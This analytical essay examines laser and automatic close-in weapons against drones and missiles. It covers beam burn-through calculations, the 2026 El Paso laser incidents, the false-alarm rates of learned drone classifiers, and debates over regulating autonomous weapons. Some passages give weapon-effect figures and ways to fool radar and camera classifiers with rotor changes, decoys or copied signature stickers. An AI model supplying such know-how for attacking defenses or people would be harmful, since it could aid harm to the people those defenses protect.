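A laser has to heat one spot faster than the heat can spread, until the target's skin melts or something behind it burns. Suppose a 60-kilowatt laser fires at a drone with an aluminum skin 2 millimeters thick, making a spot 10 centimeters wide. If half the light gets through the air and the metal absorbs 30 percent of what arrives, each square centimeter absorbs about 115 watts. Melting through takes about 520 joules per square centimeter, so the beam needs roughly 4.6 seconds. A plastic drone would probably need less.

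The width of the spot matters more than the power. If the width doubles, the same power covers four times the area, and the drone lasts 18 seconds. Keeping the spot in one place is hard, because a pointing error of a thousandth of a degree moves it 5 centimeters at 3 km. A target also lasts longer if it spins or tumbles, which spreads the heat over its surface, or if it has shielding or a reflective coating.

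Water vapor, salt, dust and smoke absorb and scatter a laser's light. Turbulent air blurs the spot, though fast-adjusting mirrors can correct some of this. If clear air removes 20 percent of the light per kilometer, about half of it reaches a target 3 km away. If haze removes 50 percent per kilometer, only an eighth gets there, so a drone that needs 5 seconds of beam in clear air needs about 20 in haze. In rain or fog the laser may not work at all.

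A laser is simpler to aim than a gun. Light covers 3 km in 10 microseconds, and a missile flying at 300 meters a second moves only 3 millimeters in that time. The system therefore doesn't have to predict where the target will be, and the beam can follow a target that turns sharply.

A missile flying straight at the ship is the main reason for having a CIWS, but it is a poor target for a laser. The beam keeps passing through the same air and heats it, and the hot air spreads the beam, an effect called thermal blooming. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a gun or an interceptor missile might suit such targets better, and notes that most laser tests have used targets crossing in front of the weapon.

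Stopping missiles also takes more power than today's shipboard lasers have. The Congressional Research Service thinks lasers of 300 kilowatts, and especially 600, could stop at least some anti-ship missiles. The US Navy wants lasers that powerful for a proposed battleship that it would start buying in the early 2030s. Even a powerful enough laser would have little time to work, because a subsonic missile closes from 3 km to 500 meters from the ship in about 8 seconds, and a supersonic one in less than 4. For now, shipboard lasers are mainly for drones and small boats.

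### Eight drones in a minute

Suppose that 20 drones flying at 50 meters a second come within 3 km of a ship with one laser. The crew has 60 seconds to stop them. If each drone needs 5 seconds of beam and the laser needs 2 seconds to re-aim, it destroys eight drones in 56 seconds, and the other twelve reach the ship. The table shows how the result changes with the crew's procedure, the weather and the number of lasers.

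| Situation | Drones destroyed in 60 s |
|---|---|
| One laser, with no wait for a person | 8 |
| An operator takes 2 s to approve each drone | 6 |
| An operator takes 15 s to identify each drone, working ahead while the beam is on the previous one | 3 |
| Haze raises the beam time to 20 s | 2 |
| Two lasers that never aim at the same drone | 16 |

The ship kills six drones instead of eight when a person quickly approves each target, and only three when the person identifies each one carefully. That gives designers a strong reason to let a computer assign the targets. A computer can also choose a good order, such as nearest first or one that saves time by keeping the laser's turns short, and it can keep two lasers from burning the same drone. A person could still decide whether to attack the group, as an officer can with a swarm of boats, but would no longer judge each drone.

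A Phalanx has a small magazine, so its crew also has a reason to save ammunition for the ship's own defense rather than shoot at something that is probably harmless. A laser removes that reason as long as the ship can power and cool it.

### Do cheap shots make crews fire sooner?

Crews should probably fire a laser more readily than a missile, up to a point, because each shot costs less. Suppose an attack drone would do $10 million of damage, a harmless drone is worth $1 million to its owner, and an interceptor missile costs $1 million. A crew that wants the lowest average loss should fire the missile if the chance of an attack is above 18 percent. With a $10 laser shot, the threshold drops to 9 percent. If the crew ignored the harmless drone's value, the laser would seem worth firing at a one-in-a-million chance of an attack. The danger is that people will overlook the cost of destroying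 a harmless drone because the shot itself costs so little. If the object might have a pilot aboard, the price of the ammunition should hardly affect the decision.

US Navy admirals have said that lasers should become the "first response" to threats within line of sight, according to 24tv.ua's *США впервые применили боевой лазер HELIOS против роя дронов*, a Russian-language report based on The War Zone. That could mean only that crews should choose the laser over a missile once they have decided to fire, but it could also encourage them to fire at objects they would otherwise have watched for longer.

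The counterargument is that a laser gives its crew more chances to avoid a mistake. Its telescope can show the target in detail before the beam comes on. The crew can use the same equipment at low power to dazzle a drone's camera, then move to limited damage and finally to destruction. Unlike a gun, a laser leaves no rounds in the air when the operator switches it off, and no shells fall beyond the target.

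An operator supervising an automatic laser could stop a shot before it destroys the target. If a drone can survive five seconds of beam, an operator who needs about three seconds to check a display and stop the weapon might still save it. The same operator would be too slow to protect the pilot of an aircraft, because the beam can injure the pilot's eyes in a fraction of a second, long before it damages the aircraft.

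### The beam beyond the target

Laser light that misses its target keeps going in a straight line. Suppose a ship uses a mirror 30 centimeters wide to focus a 60-kilowatt beam on a drone 3 km away. Beyond the drone, the beam widens by about 10 centimeters per kilometer. A hundred kilometers from the ship, it is about 10 meters wide and would deliver about 760 watts per square meter if the air absorbed none of it. The usual eye safety limit for this kind of invisible light is about 50 watts per square meter. Air absorbs much of a beam that runs along the sea but far less of one that points upward, so the laser can endanger people in aircraft that are much too far away for it to damage. It can also damage satellite sensors.

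Reflections are less predictable. If a dull surface scatters a tenth of the beam in all directions, the light exceeds the same limit only within about 6 meters of the target. A flat, shiny panel can send a much larger share in one direction, and nobody can predict where a tumbling drone will reflect it. Fog and dust near the beam also scatter light toward people's eyes. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it does not cover incidental blinding by military lasers used against equipment.

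An automatic cut-off suits a laser better than a gun because the light stops at once. A ship can permanently block its laser from firing toward its own mast and deck, as it does with its guns, but the blocked area around an aircraft has to move with the aircraft. An airliner 10 km away that flies across the line of sight at 250 meters a second moves about 1.4 degrees in a second, so a computer that shuts off the beam within 3 degrees of any aircraft has about two seconds before the airliner reaches the beam. Some observatories that shine lasers into the sky already use receivers that close a shutter when an aircraft's transponder comes near the beam. Such a receiver would not protect an aircraft that isn't transmitting, which in wartime could include friendly jets.

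Satellites are easier to protect because their orbits are predictable. The American military has a Laser Clearinghouse that compares planned laser use with satellite positions and tells operators when and where not to fire. A ship could load these times and directions in advance, so the restriction would not delay its response to a surprise attack. The rules for HELIOS, DragonFire and Iron Beam, three of the best-known laser weapons, don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether their cut-offs still apply in combat or whether a captain can override them.

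### El Paso and Fort Hancock

Clearance failed in El Paso, Texas, in February 2026. Late on 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the airspace over the city closed up to 18,000 feet for ten days but reopened it about eight hours later. The Trump administration blamed a drone from a Mexican drug cartel. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) cites several government and airline sources who said the FAA acted because the Pentagon wanted to use a high-energy laser near the city's airport before a 20 February meeting at which the FAA was to review the danger to aircraft. The FAA had asked for 24 hours to assess the risk, according to a New York Times report summarized in *Flights resume at El Paso airport as FAA lifts temporary closure order* (Dreier, 2026).

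NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that U.S. Customs and Border Protection had used the laser earlier that week, with the Pentagon's permission, to shoot down a supposed cartel drone. The object now appears to have been a party balloon.

*Texas U.S. Senator Ted Cruz reacts to brief FAA closure* (Langford, Birenbaum and Nguyen, 2026) quotes an industry official who gave another explanation, that the military was flying its own drones near the airport without telling the FAA. Both problems may have contributed, but later reporting supports the laser explanation. The Associated Press wrote in March that the deployment of lasers had led to two sudden closures in Texas (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). In June a congressman was still asking for an official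 report on the closure (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*).

No aircraft is known to have been harmed, but the closure forced medical evacuation flights to divert to an airport more than 40 miles away and kept surgical equipment from reaching hospitals.

The other closure followed about two weeks later. Near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso, the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection (Slayton, 2026, *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*). According to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*, the border agency had not told the Pentagon about the flight, and the same laser system had hit the balloon. Three Democratic members of Congress blamed poor training and coordination in a statement quoted in *Pentagon shoots down US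 Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026).

None of these reports mentions automatic fire, so people probably made the mistakes. The mistakes weaken the argument that a laser crew will use its extra time to look carefully, since a balloon drifts slowly and looks little like a drone through a good telescope. They also suggest that the threshold for firing depends on more than price. Officials would hardly have allowed anyone to fire a rapid-fire gun near a city of almost 700,000 people, but a laser drops no shells, which made it possible to fire there and hit the wrong target.

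In late August the military used a laser against three drones in the Rio Grande Valley, farther down the border. *U.S. Military Uses New Laser Technology to Down 'Cartel-Linked' Drones* (Llanos, 2026) reports that Northern Command called this the first high-energy laser strike on drones linked to cartels. By 7 September the total had reached 11 drones, and officials claimed that drone activity in the area had dropped by about 75 percent, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Two weeks is too short to tell whether the pilots gave up, moved elsewhere or paused. Officials also told CBS News that they now coordinate regularly with the FAA. This coordination addresses the failure in El Paso more directly than any change to the laser would.

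### DragonFire, Iron Beam and HELIOS

Navies have long promised working lasers. The US Navy declared a 30-kilowatt laser on USS Ponce "operational" in December 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, which covers the fiscal year 2026 budget, reports that the US military still had no established program to buy such weapons in quantity.

Britain's DragonFire is a 50-kilowatt laser for the Royal Navy's Type 45 destroyers. Tom's Hardware's *UK confirms drone-killing DragonFire laser weapon for Royal Navy destroyers by 2027* reports that the government has ordered two for £316 million, and that the laser shot down drones flying at up to 650 km/h in trials in 2025. A drone at that speed crosses 3 km in less than 17 seconds, which is enough time to engage two targets if each takes 7 seconds, as in the earlier example. In July 2026 a British official would not confirm that the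 first laser would be installed in 2027 (Thomas, 2026, *UK official fails to confirm 2027 timeline for Type 45 lasers*). By November the first installation was still planned for 2027 (Servaes, 2026, *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials*). Britain has said little publicly about who will identify the targets or fire.

Iron Beam, an Israeli laser from the maker of Trophy, protects areas on land rather than a single ship or vehicle. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that it destroys a target four to five seconds after locking on, at ranges of up to 10 km. In tests in 2026, it was run from the control center of Iron Dome, Israel's short-range missile defense. Commanders there are meant to switch between laser and missile depending on the threat, the cost and which weapon is available,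 but that doesn't settle whether a person will approve each shot.

Reports conflict about whether Iron Beam has fired in combat. SAN's *Israel uses Iron Beam laser to shoot down rockets for first time* reports that it shot down Hezbollah rockets in 2026, but Lappin writes in *Lasers against Hezbollah* that the military had not confirmed any use. According to Zomer (2026), in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*, a senior defense official said in August that the army had received only one system, in December 2025, and that it was still not operational. Any use before August was probably occasional at most.

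Israel's better combat evidence comes from smaller lasers, which shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in late 2024. The air force says it needs 14 Iron Beam batteries to make a significant difference, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*. The newspaper's sources expected lasers to play a larger role by the end of 2026.

The American HELIOS is the only one of the three already on a warship. USS Preble has carried the 60-kilowatt laser since 2022, and no other ship has one. It shot down four drones in a 2025 demonstration, after at least one in 2024, according to the Romanian report *O arma laser experimentală a Marinei SUA a doborât patru drone* from Digi24. The count of four comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Gameblog's *L'armée américaine parvient à abattre des drones avec une technologie inédite* points out that nobody has said how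 long the laser took to shoot down each drone or how fast it moved to the next one. Those two numbers determine how large a swarm the ship could survive.

HELIOS is part of the Aegis combat system, which finds the target by radar and passes the track to the laser. The laser's telescope then takes over tracking. A Lockheed Martin manager quoted by the Congressional Research Service says that the operator can aim at a drone's camera or bring the whole drone down, so the operator at least chooses what to damage. It is unclear from this description whether the operator also has to identify the drone and approve the shot. A laser that already takes its targets from Aegis would need few new parts to fire without approval.

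## What changes when a learned classifier picks the target?

Whether a gun or laser could safely fire at drones without a person's approval depends largely on how well its software can tell drones from everything else in the air. Fixed target criteria like Phalanx's do this poorly for slow objects, so engineers are turning to learned classifiers, which are programs trained on thousands of labeled examples to sort objects into classes.

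Fixed criteria are much easier to check than a learned classifier. An engineer can read a rule such as "reject anything slower than 200 meters a second" and work out which aircraft it lets through without running a test. A learned classifier contains no such rule, because training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program labels most of its examples correctly. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) tested image detectors with up to 44 million weights. Nobody can work out how such a detector will behave by reading its weights, so engineers have to judge it by its results on test images.

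A learned classifier can follow rules that no programmer would have written. In some of the thermal videos, the camera had printed text over the picture, and one detector labeled stray characters as drones.

### Why drones create the demand

Birds and small drones can give equally weak radar echoes and fly at similar heights and speeds (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, 2023). There are also far more birds. At six sites in Britain and France, a drone-detection radar covering a quarter circle out to 7.5 km recorded an average of 6,500 to 11,200 tracks an hour, almost none of which would have been drones.

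A hobbyist, a friendly unit and an enemy may also all fly the same commercial drone, so a classifier that recognizes every drone still can't determine which ones to shoot. At Fort Hancock, the laser's target was a drone, but it belonged to the border agency.

### From radar echo to shot

A drone's rotors give the radar a more distinctive signal. Spinning blades and beating wings both slightly shift the frequency of the echo, an effect called micro-Doppler, and a computer can plot the shifts over time as an image. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) gives typical figures. The blades of a DJI Phantom 4, a common quadcopter, are 12 centimeters long and turn about 80 times a second, so their tips move at 60 meters a second. A bird's wings beat only 3 to 12 times a second.

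A neural network then turns the image into a score for each class, perhaps 0.90 for "drone", 0.08 for "bird" and 0.02 for "aircraft". If engineers have set the threshold at 0.85, the software labels the track a drone. The score of 0.90 doesn't mean there is a 90 percent chance that the object is a drone. In many networks the scores must add up to one, so the network divides that total among the classes it knows even when the object is unlike anything in its training data.

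The rotor echo is also 30 to 100 times weaker than the echo from the drone's body. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so a radar that can just detect the body at 6 km could detect the rotors only within about 2 to 2.5 km. Ahmad and colleagues point out that roof fans and air conditioners produce similar signals.

The effect of the classifier's label depends on the weapon. If the classifier advises an operator, the label may move the track to the top of a list or point a camera at it. A false alarm wastes some of the operator's attention, so engineers can set a low threshold and miss fewer drones. If the classifier releases fire, the label starts the shooting, so engineers need a higher threshold and the weapon will miss more drones.

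The trade-off between missed drones and false detections can be large. Lenhard and colleagues trained two detectors on the same images. The first missed 42 percent of the drones, and 37 percent of its detections were false. The second missed 54 percent, but only 3 percent of its detections were false.

### Two thousand false alarms for each attack

Suppose a ship's sensors pick up 2,000 harmless tracks a day and the classifier mistakes 0.1 percent of them for attack drones, producing two false alarms a day. If a real attack comes once in 1,000 days, the crew gets about 2,000 false alarms for each real attack. Almost every alarm is therefore false, even though the classifier is right about 99.9 percent of harmless tracks.

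The figure of 2,000 tracks may be low, at least near land. Ahmad and colleagues describe a radar that recorded about 157,000 to 268,000 tracks a day, depending on the site. At the same error rate, that many tracks would produce about 157 to 268 false alarms a day. A gun system would process only nearby tracks, and there are fewer birds far out at sea, but a ship in a harbor or strait could have similar numbers.

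A much larger share of alarms is real during a battle. If ten drones attack in one day and the classifier recognizes them all, ten of that day's twelve alarms are real. Automatic mode could be reasonable during a raid but reckless on an ordinary night in port, so a commander still has to decide when to switch it on.

### Confirmation by a second look

A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms if it seldom makes the same mistakes as the first. The table continues the example for the case where both sensors recognize the real attack.

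| Share of false alarms that the second sensor confirms | False alarms left in 1,000 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no help) | 2,000 | 1 in 2,001 |
| 30% | 600 | 1 in 601 |
| 1% | 20 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 in 3 |

The last row applies if the second sensor is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated. In practice, errors often occur together. If the radar classifier mistakes a gliding gull for a drone, it will probably do so again a second later, so repeating the radar measurement reduces errors from random noise more than errors from lookalikes. Adding a camera helps more because it records shape instead of rotor motion. But a distant bird may be a dot on the camera and a weak echo on the radar, and both classifiers may misidentify it.

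Drones built to look like birds could fool both radar and cameras. In *Machine learning classification of drones, birds, and bird-like drones using radar micro-Doppler*, Nucum (2025) proposed a system that combines the separate decisions of a radar classifier and a camera classifier, and collected real recordings of birds, ordinary drones and bird-like drones to test it.

Drones fly slowly enough that a defense has time to confirm a classification over several radar updates. The radar in Ahmad's review updates about every 0.27 seconds, so ten updates take about 2.7 seconds. In that time, a drone at 50 meters a second flies 135 meters, while a subsonic missile flies about 800. *Hierarchical Trustworthy Inference for UAV/Bird Classification Under Track Data Imprecision* (2026) reports that a method that accumulates evidence over time outperformed some leading classifiers on real radar tracks.

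Requiring two sensors to agree also lets more attackers through. If each sensor recognizes 90 percent of drones and their misses are independent, both will recognize the same drone only 81 percent of the time.

### How classifiers do on unfamiliar drones and cameras

Classifiers tend to do much worse on data unlike their training data. Lenhard and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trained detectors on three public collections of thermal video and tested each one on all three. On the largest collection, 3 percent of detections were false for a model trained on that collection and 76 percent for a model trained on other images. In the worst case, a model missed almost every drone in a collection filmed from the air and shown in false colors.

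Even a change of camera lowered a detector's score. When two cameras filmed the same flights, a detector trained on the first camera's images scored 0.46 out of 1 on the second camera's images, compared with 0.69 for a detector trained on images from the second camera.

The background mattered too. One detector missed 12 percent of drones in scenes over water, 22 percent against the sky and 64 percent among buildings, which suggests that it would miss fewer drones when defending a ship than when defending a tank in a town.

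These miss rates are for single video frames. A tracker receives many frames a second, so it can still follow a drone that the detector misses in half of them. But the misses cluster where the drone is tiny, in front of a building or about as warm as its surroundings, so waiting for more frames helps less than it would if the misses were random. The researchers also used public data and standard training settings, and armies may have better data.

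Results are similar for detectors that use ordinary video. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, lists one detector that scored 0.97 on one dataset, 0.68 on another and 0.50 on a third that contains many birds. *UAV-DETR* (2026) describes a newer detector that still mistakes some birds for drones when the birds have a similar shape and fly close to a real drone.

A new type of drone is even harder to recognize. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan simulated radar signals from four familiar classes and two types of drone that the classifier had never seen. With their best training method, the classifier labeled 91 percent of the familiar objects correctly. But across four training methods, it rated an unfamiliar drone as stranger than a familiar object only 45 to 56 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. The software could sort the two new types into separate groups,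 but that is little use in a gun system that doesn't first flag them as new.

Radio signals may work better. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports about 96 percent accuracy in a test with 25 drone types, some of them unfamiliar. But the method works only if the drone transmits, and a drone that navigates by itself or trails a fiber-optic cable may not transmit.

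Many researchers generate training data by computer because real recordings are scarce. In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a classifier for drones and birds on 237,600 generated samples, and demonstrated it only in simulation. In *SimD3*, Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) created 178,639 artificial images with 15 drone models and eight bird models. They acknowledge that software trained only on artificial images often does worse on real ones.

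### Choosing where a laser burns

A learned classifier can also choose which part of a drone to hit. A laser has to hold its beam on one spot for several seconds. Operators currently look for a weak point by comparing the drone's image with a reference picture. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers* describes software that would do this for them by identifying the drone, estimating which way it is facing, selecting the aim point and keeping the beam there.

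The researchers used 100,000 computer-generated images of one aircraft, the American Reaper drone, and 77,077 real images of a small titanium model of it. Mirrors made the model look like a full-size drone about 5 km away. Training on the real images alone gave the smallest errors. From a distance, a drone flying toward the laser has the same outline as one flying away, so the researchers added simulated radar data on the drone's direction of travel.

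The school warns that software trained on a Reaper may not work reliably on other drones. It gave the model to the Navy's center at Dahlgren for field tests and further training, with an operator supervising.

Letting software choose where on a target to aim is safer than letting it choose the target. Aiming at the wrong part of an enemy drone delays the crew by a few seconds, but if the software picks the wrong object, the laser may burn a friendly aircraft. Faster aiming does, however, leave a supervisor less time to stop the shot.

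### What the makers claim

Most announcements from 2025 and 2026 claim that machine learning helps find or track targets. L3Harris (2025) demonstrated software that it says detects drones faster and at longer ranges than current systems, even when buildings or clouds partly hide them. Leonardo DRS says its naval counter-drone package uses AI for combining sensor data and for command and control (Taylor, 2026, *Counter-UAS system for autonomous surface vessels unveiled by Leonardo DRS at Sea-Air-Space*). The company showed the package on an uncrewed boat, so any supervisor would have to work remotely.

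Defence Blog's *Leonardo DRS orders new AI-enabled counter-drone system from Axon Vision* (2026) reports a $350,000 order for a system from the Israeli company Axon Vision, with trials on ground vehicles planned for 2026. The company says the system covers detection, classification, tracking and interception. "Interception" could mean that the system aims the weapon for a gunner to fire or that it fires by itself.

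The division of labor between software and operator is clearer for Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount that the US Marine Corps chose in July 2026. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that the Army and Navy already use it. Its software finds, identifies and tracks a target and aims the gun, and an operator approves the shot. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* argues that this approval means little once the software has selected and recommended the target. The maker replies that Bullfrog has "robust software protections" against fully autonomous engagement. If only software prevents such engagement, a later update could presumably allow it.

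Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026) describes a Pentagon request for software that helps remotely operated guns distinguish drones from birds. The software must detect drones more than 600 meters away, and the gun must be able to hit them at 100 meters or more. The request also requires a human in the loop. A drone flying at the specified speed of 30 meters a second takes almost 17 seconds to get from 600 meters to 100, which leaves time for a person to approve the shot.

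None of these announcements clearly describes a weapon that picks its target with a learned classifier and fires without a person's approval. Such a weapon may exist, but the public claims are not evidence of it.

### Deceiving a classifier

An attacker can also exploit fixed criteria, for instance by flying below the minimum target speed, but the defenders know about that weakness because they wrote the rule. An attacker may find a weakness in a learned classifier before the defenders do.

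Simple changes, such as blade guards or plastic blades, weaken a drone's rotor echo. In *μDopplerTag*, Yerushalimov, Vovchuk and colleagues (2026) put stickers on drone blades to give each drone a distinctive radar signature. They meant the stickers to identify cooperative drones, and a force could use them to mark its own. But a sticker gives the same signal to every radar, unlike a transponder that answers a coded challenge. An enemy who recovered a marked drone might be able to copy the sticker.

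An attacker can also use deception to make the weapon fire. An attacker who learns what the software treats as a drone could release cheap objects that it would mistake for one. The gun would waste ammunition on these decoys, and its bullets might hit something behind them.

### Retraining and renewed certification

Manufacturers keep changing drones, so a classifier needs regular retraining. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) says engineers can now produce new weights for the Aegis combat system in hours instead of weeks. The weights help the radar separate real threats from other tracks. Automated tests check the weights, which run on the same certified software as before. The company wants to move the data processing onto the ships.

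Keeping the surrounding software unchanged is only partly reassuring, because new weights can change what the system recognizes as a threat. An engineer who lowers a minimum speed from 200 to 150 meters a second knows which objects the change affects. But retraining the classifier on a new drone can also change how it treats birds and aircraft it used to label correctly, so testers need to repeat the old tests and add new ones.

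Recorded tracks make this much easier than a live test. To be 95 percent sure that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million, testers need about 3 million harmless tracks without a false alarm. The radar in Ahmad's review would record that many in 11 to 19 days, and engineers could replay them after every update. But somebody has to identify each object, which is difficult for thousands of wild birds. Recorded tracks also can't include a tactic that no enemy has used yet.

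Frequent updates can also make a weapon hard to evaluate. The Pentagon's test office declined to judge Iron Fist's effectiveness because its maker kept changing the software during the tests. A navy that changed its classifier's weights every week would have the same problem unless it froze one version long enough to test it.

### Could better recognition prevent false engagements?

Phalanx's fixed criteria can't distinguish a missile from a friendly jet on the same course. A classifier trained on both might, and it might also recognize chaff or falling wreckage. The gun could keep its fixed criteria for starting an engagement and use the classifier only to block shots at anything it recognizes as friendly or harmless.

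In the earlier comparison, an automatic gun stops half of surprise attacks, each successful attack kills 37 people, and the gun shoots down a friendly two-person aircraft once in 10,000 days. If a veto spared 90 percent of those aircraft but also wrongly blocked 2 percent of shots at missiles, it would save an average of 0.00018 lives a day and lead to an average of 0.37 more deaths per attack. It would save more people than it killed only if attacks came less than about once in 2,000 days.

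The larger benefit could come from captains leaving the gun in automatic mode. A captain who keeps it on standby for fear of hitting friendly jets might switch if he trusted the veto. Under the same assumptions, switching would save about 18 lives per attack.

The captain would need good evidence before trusting the classifier. One of the thermal detectors that Lenhard and colleagues tested repeatedly labeled aircraft as drones. It had learned only to find drones, so a classifier also trained to recognize aircraft might do better. Testers would have to show this with the types of aircraft that fly near the ship.

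Letting the classifier veto shots also works only where the fixed criteria already exclude most harmless objects. Criteria that admit slow drones also admit nearly every bird, so the classifier would have to pick the targets, and any unfamiliar object it mislabeled as a drone could be fired on.

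## How did these weapons become accepted, and do the reasons hold?

Phalanx first went to sea in 1980, the year governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the treaty's protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but countries have yet to agree on one for autonomous weapons. Navies bought automatic guns to stop fast missiles, and there seems to have been little public argument about whether a machine should decide to fire. By the time that argument grew, after 2012, dozens of countries already had automatic defenses. Many participants treated these defenses as a tolerable exception for five main reasons: the targets are objects, the weapon defends its own ship or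 vehicle, its action is brief and local, people supervise it, and nothing slower works.

### How the machine took over the shot

Engineers automated naval guns in small steps. Bode and Watts recount that in the Second World War, a gunner using the US Navy's Mark 14 sight kept an enemy aircraft in his crosshairs by hand while the sight calculated how far ahead of it to aim. The gunner still chose the target and fired. Faster aircraft and guided missiles left crews less time, so engineers automated more of the work. After the loss of the Eilat, they built a gun that could do all of this work. Bode and Watts cite a 2017 estimate that more than 45 countries had about 2,000 close-in weapons on their ships.

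None of these steps required anyone to decide whether machines may kill people. A navy buying Phalanx was deciding whether to trust a radar and a computer to stop a missile, and it could still keep the gun in manual mode.

### What campaigners and governments said after 2012

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it said did not yet exist. It classed Phalanx, the land version of Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's Mantis base-defense gun as automatic instead. The distinction comes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who says an automatic machine carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, like a robot arm painting a car. Human Rights Watch thought these defenses were less dangerous to civilians because they were stationary and destroyed munitions rather than launching attacks.

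However, it also quoted Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who said that an operator of the land-based gun has only half a second to override it. It warned that even a successful interception could shower a populated area with shrapnel, and it called for further study.

Two days after that report, the US Department of Defense issued the first version of its directive on autonomy in weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to select targets other than people in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". Human Rights Watch compared these weapons to Phalanx and said that its proposed ban would not cover them. Both positions would let navies keep such weapons, although the Pentagon called them autonomous and Human Rights Watch called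 them automatic. The 2023 version of the directive still exempts them from senior review.

Britain's definition of autonomous weapons excluded these systems altogether. Its military doctrine of 2011 and 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which Phalanx does not. In 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". In automatic mode, that is true only if switching the gun on counts as authorizing its shots. Bode and Watts report that a House of Lords committee later asked the government to bring its definition into line with other countries'.

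In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, concluded that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay under meaningful human control. The table compares the coalition's reasons, as Bode and Watts quote them, with the two positions of 2012.

| Reason | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | US directive, 2012 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
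| Targets are objects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defends its own platform | Defensive use in general | Local defense | Not given |
| Brief and local | Stationary | Local | Tight limits in a controlled setting |
| People supervise it | Doubtful | Required | Yes, by override |
| No slower method works | Not given | Time-critical or saturation attacks | Not given |

All three positions rely on the targets being objects. The two campaign groups discussed guns and missile batteries rather than the systems on tanks, and Bode and Watts also left vehicle systems out of their study. SIPRI did examine vehicle systems in 2017, and wrote that little was known about the doctrines that govern them or their effects on civilians and friendly forces.

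### The 2026 conference

On 21 November 2026, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva agreed to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had already adopted a report by consensus on 4 September and agreed on elements of a possible instrument.

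The conference did not settle how the instrument will treat close-in weapons or vehicle protection systems. The press accounts describe autonomous weapons broadly enough to include Phalanx in automatic mode, so the drafters will need either an exception for it or rules it can meet.

The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. These three countries make Phalanx, the AK-630, Arena and Trophy. The article does not connect their opposition to these defenses, and all three make many other weapons that a treaty might restrict. But the convention works by consensus, so a draft that outlawed automatic ship defense would have almost no chance of being adopted.

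The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Phalanx would probably be restricted rather than banned. In 2021 the Red Cross suggested restrictions such as limits on the types of target, on the duration and area of use, and on use where civilians are present. A ship on the open sea could meet such limits, but a tank in an inhabited street could not meet a strict rule about civilians.

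### Objects with people inside

Missiles and grenades carry no people, so destroying one kills nobody directly. This reason holds well for vehicle systems, at least while they fire only at munitions and drones. It holds less well for Phalanx, which also engages aircraft. An aircraft counts as an object under the American directive, but it may have a crew. A rule against selecting humans as targets doesn't protect the pilot, because the computer selects the aircraft as a fast object.

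The reason also covers only what the weapon aims at, not the people nearby. Phalanx is known to have killed two people, and both died after the gun had correctly hit an uncrewed drone.

Still, buyers seem to treat weapons aimed at people differently. SIPRI describes robotic sentry guns, which resemble close-in weapons but usually target people. DODAAM, a South Korean company, designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to carry out the whole sequence by itself. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then order the shot. The company says that all its current customers use that mode. This is a manufacturer's claim about one product, but it suggests that these buyers were unwilling to accept automatic fire at people even after three decades of Phalanx.

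A navy can point the same gun at a missile or at a person. Bode and Watts quote the Russian arms exporter's claim that a newer AK-630 can also fire at troops on shore, though that doesn't mean it does so automatically.

### Defending a vehicle that is attacking

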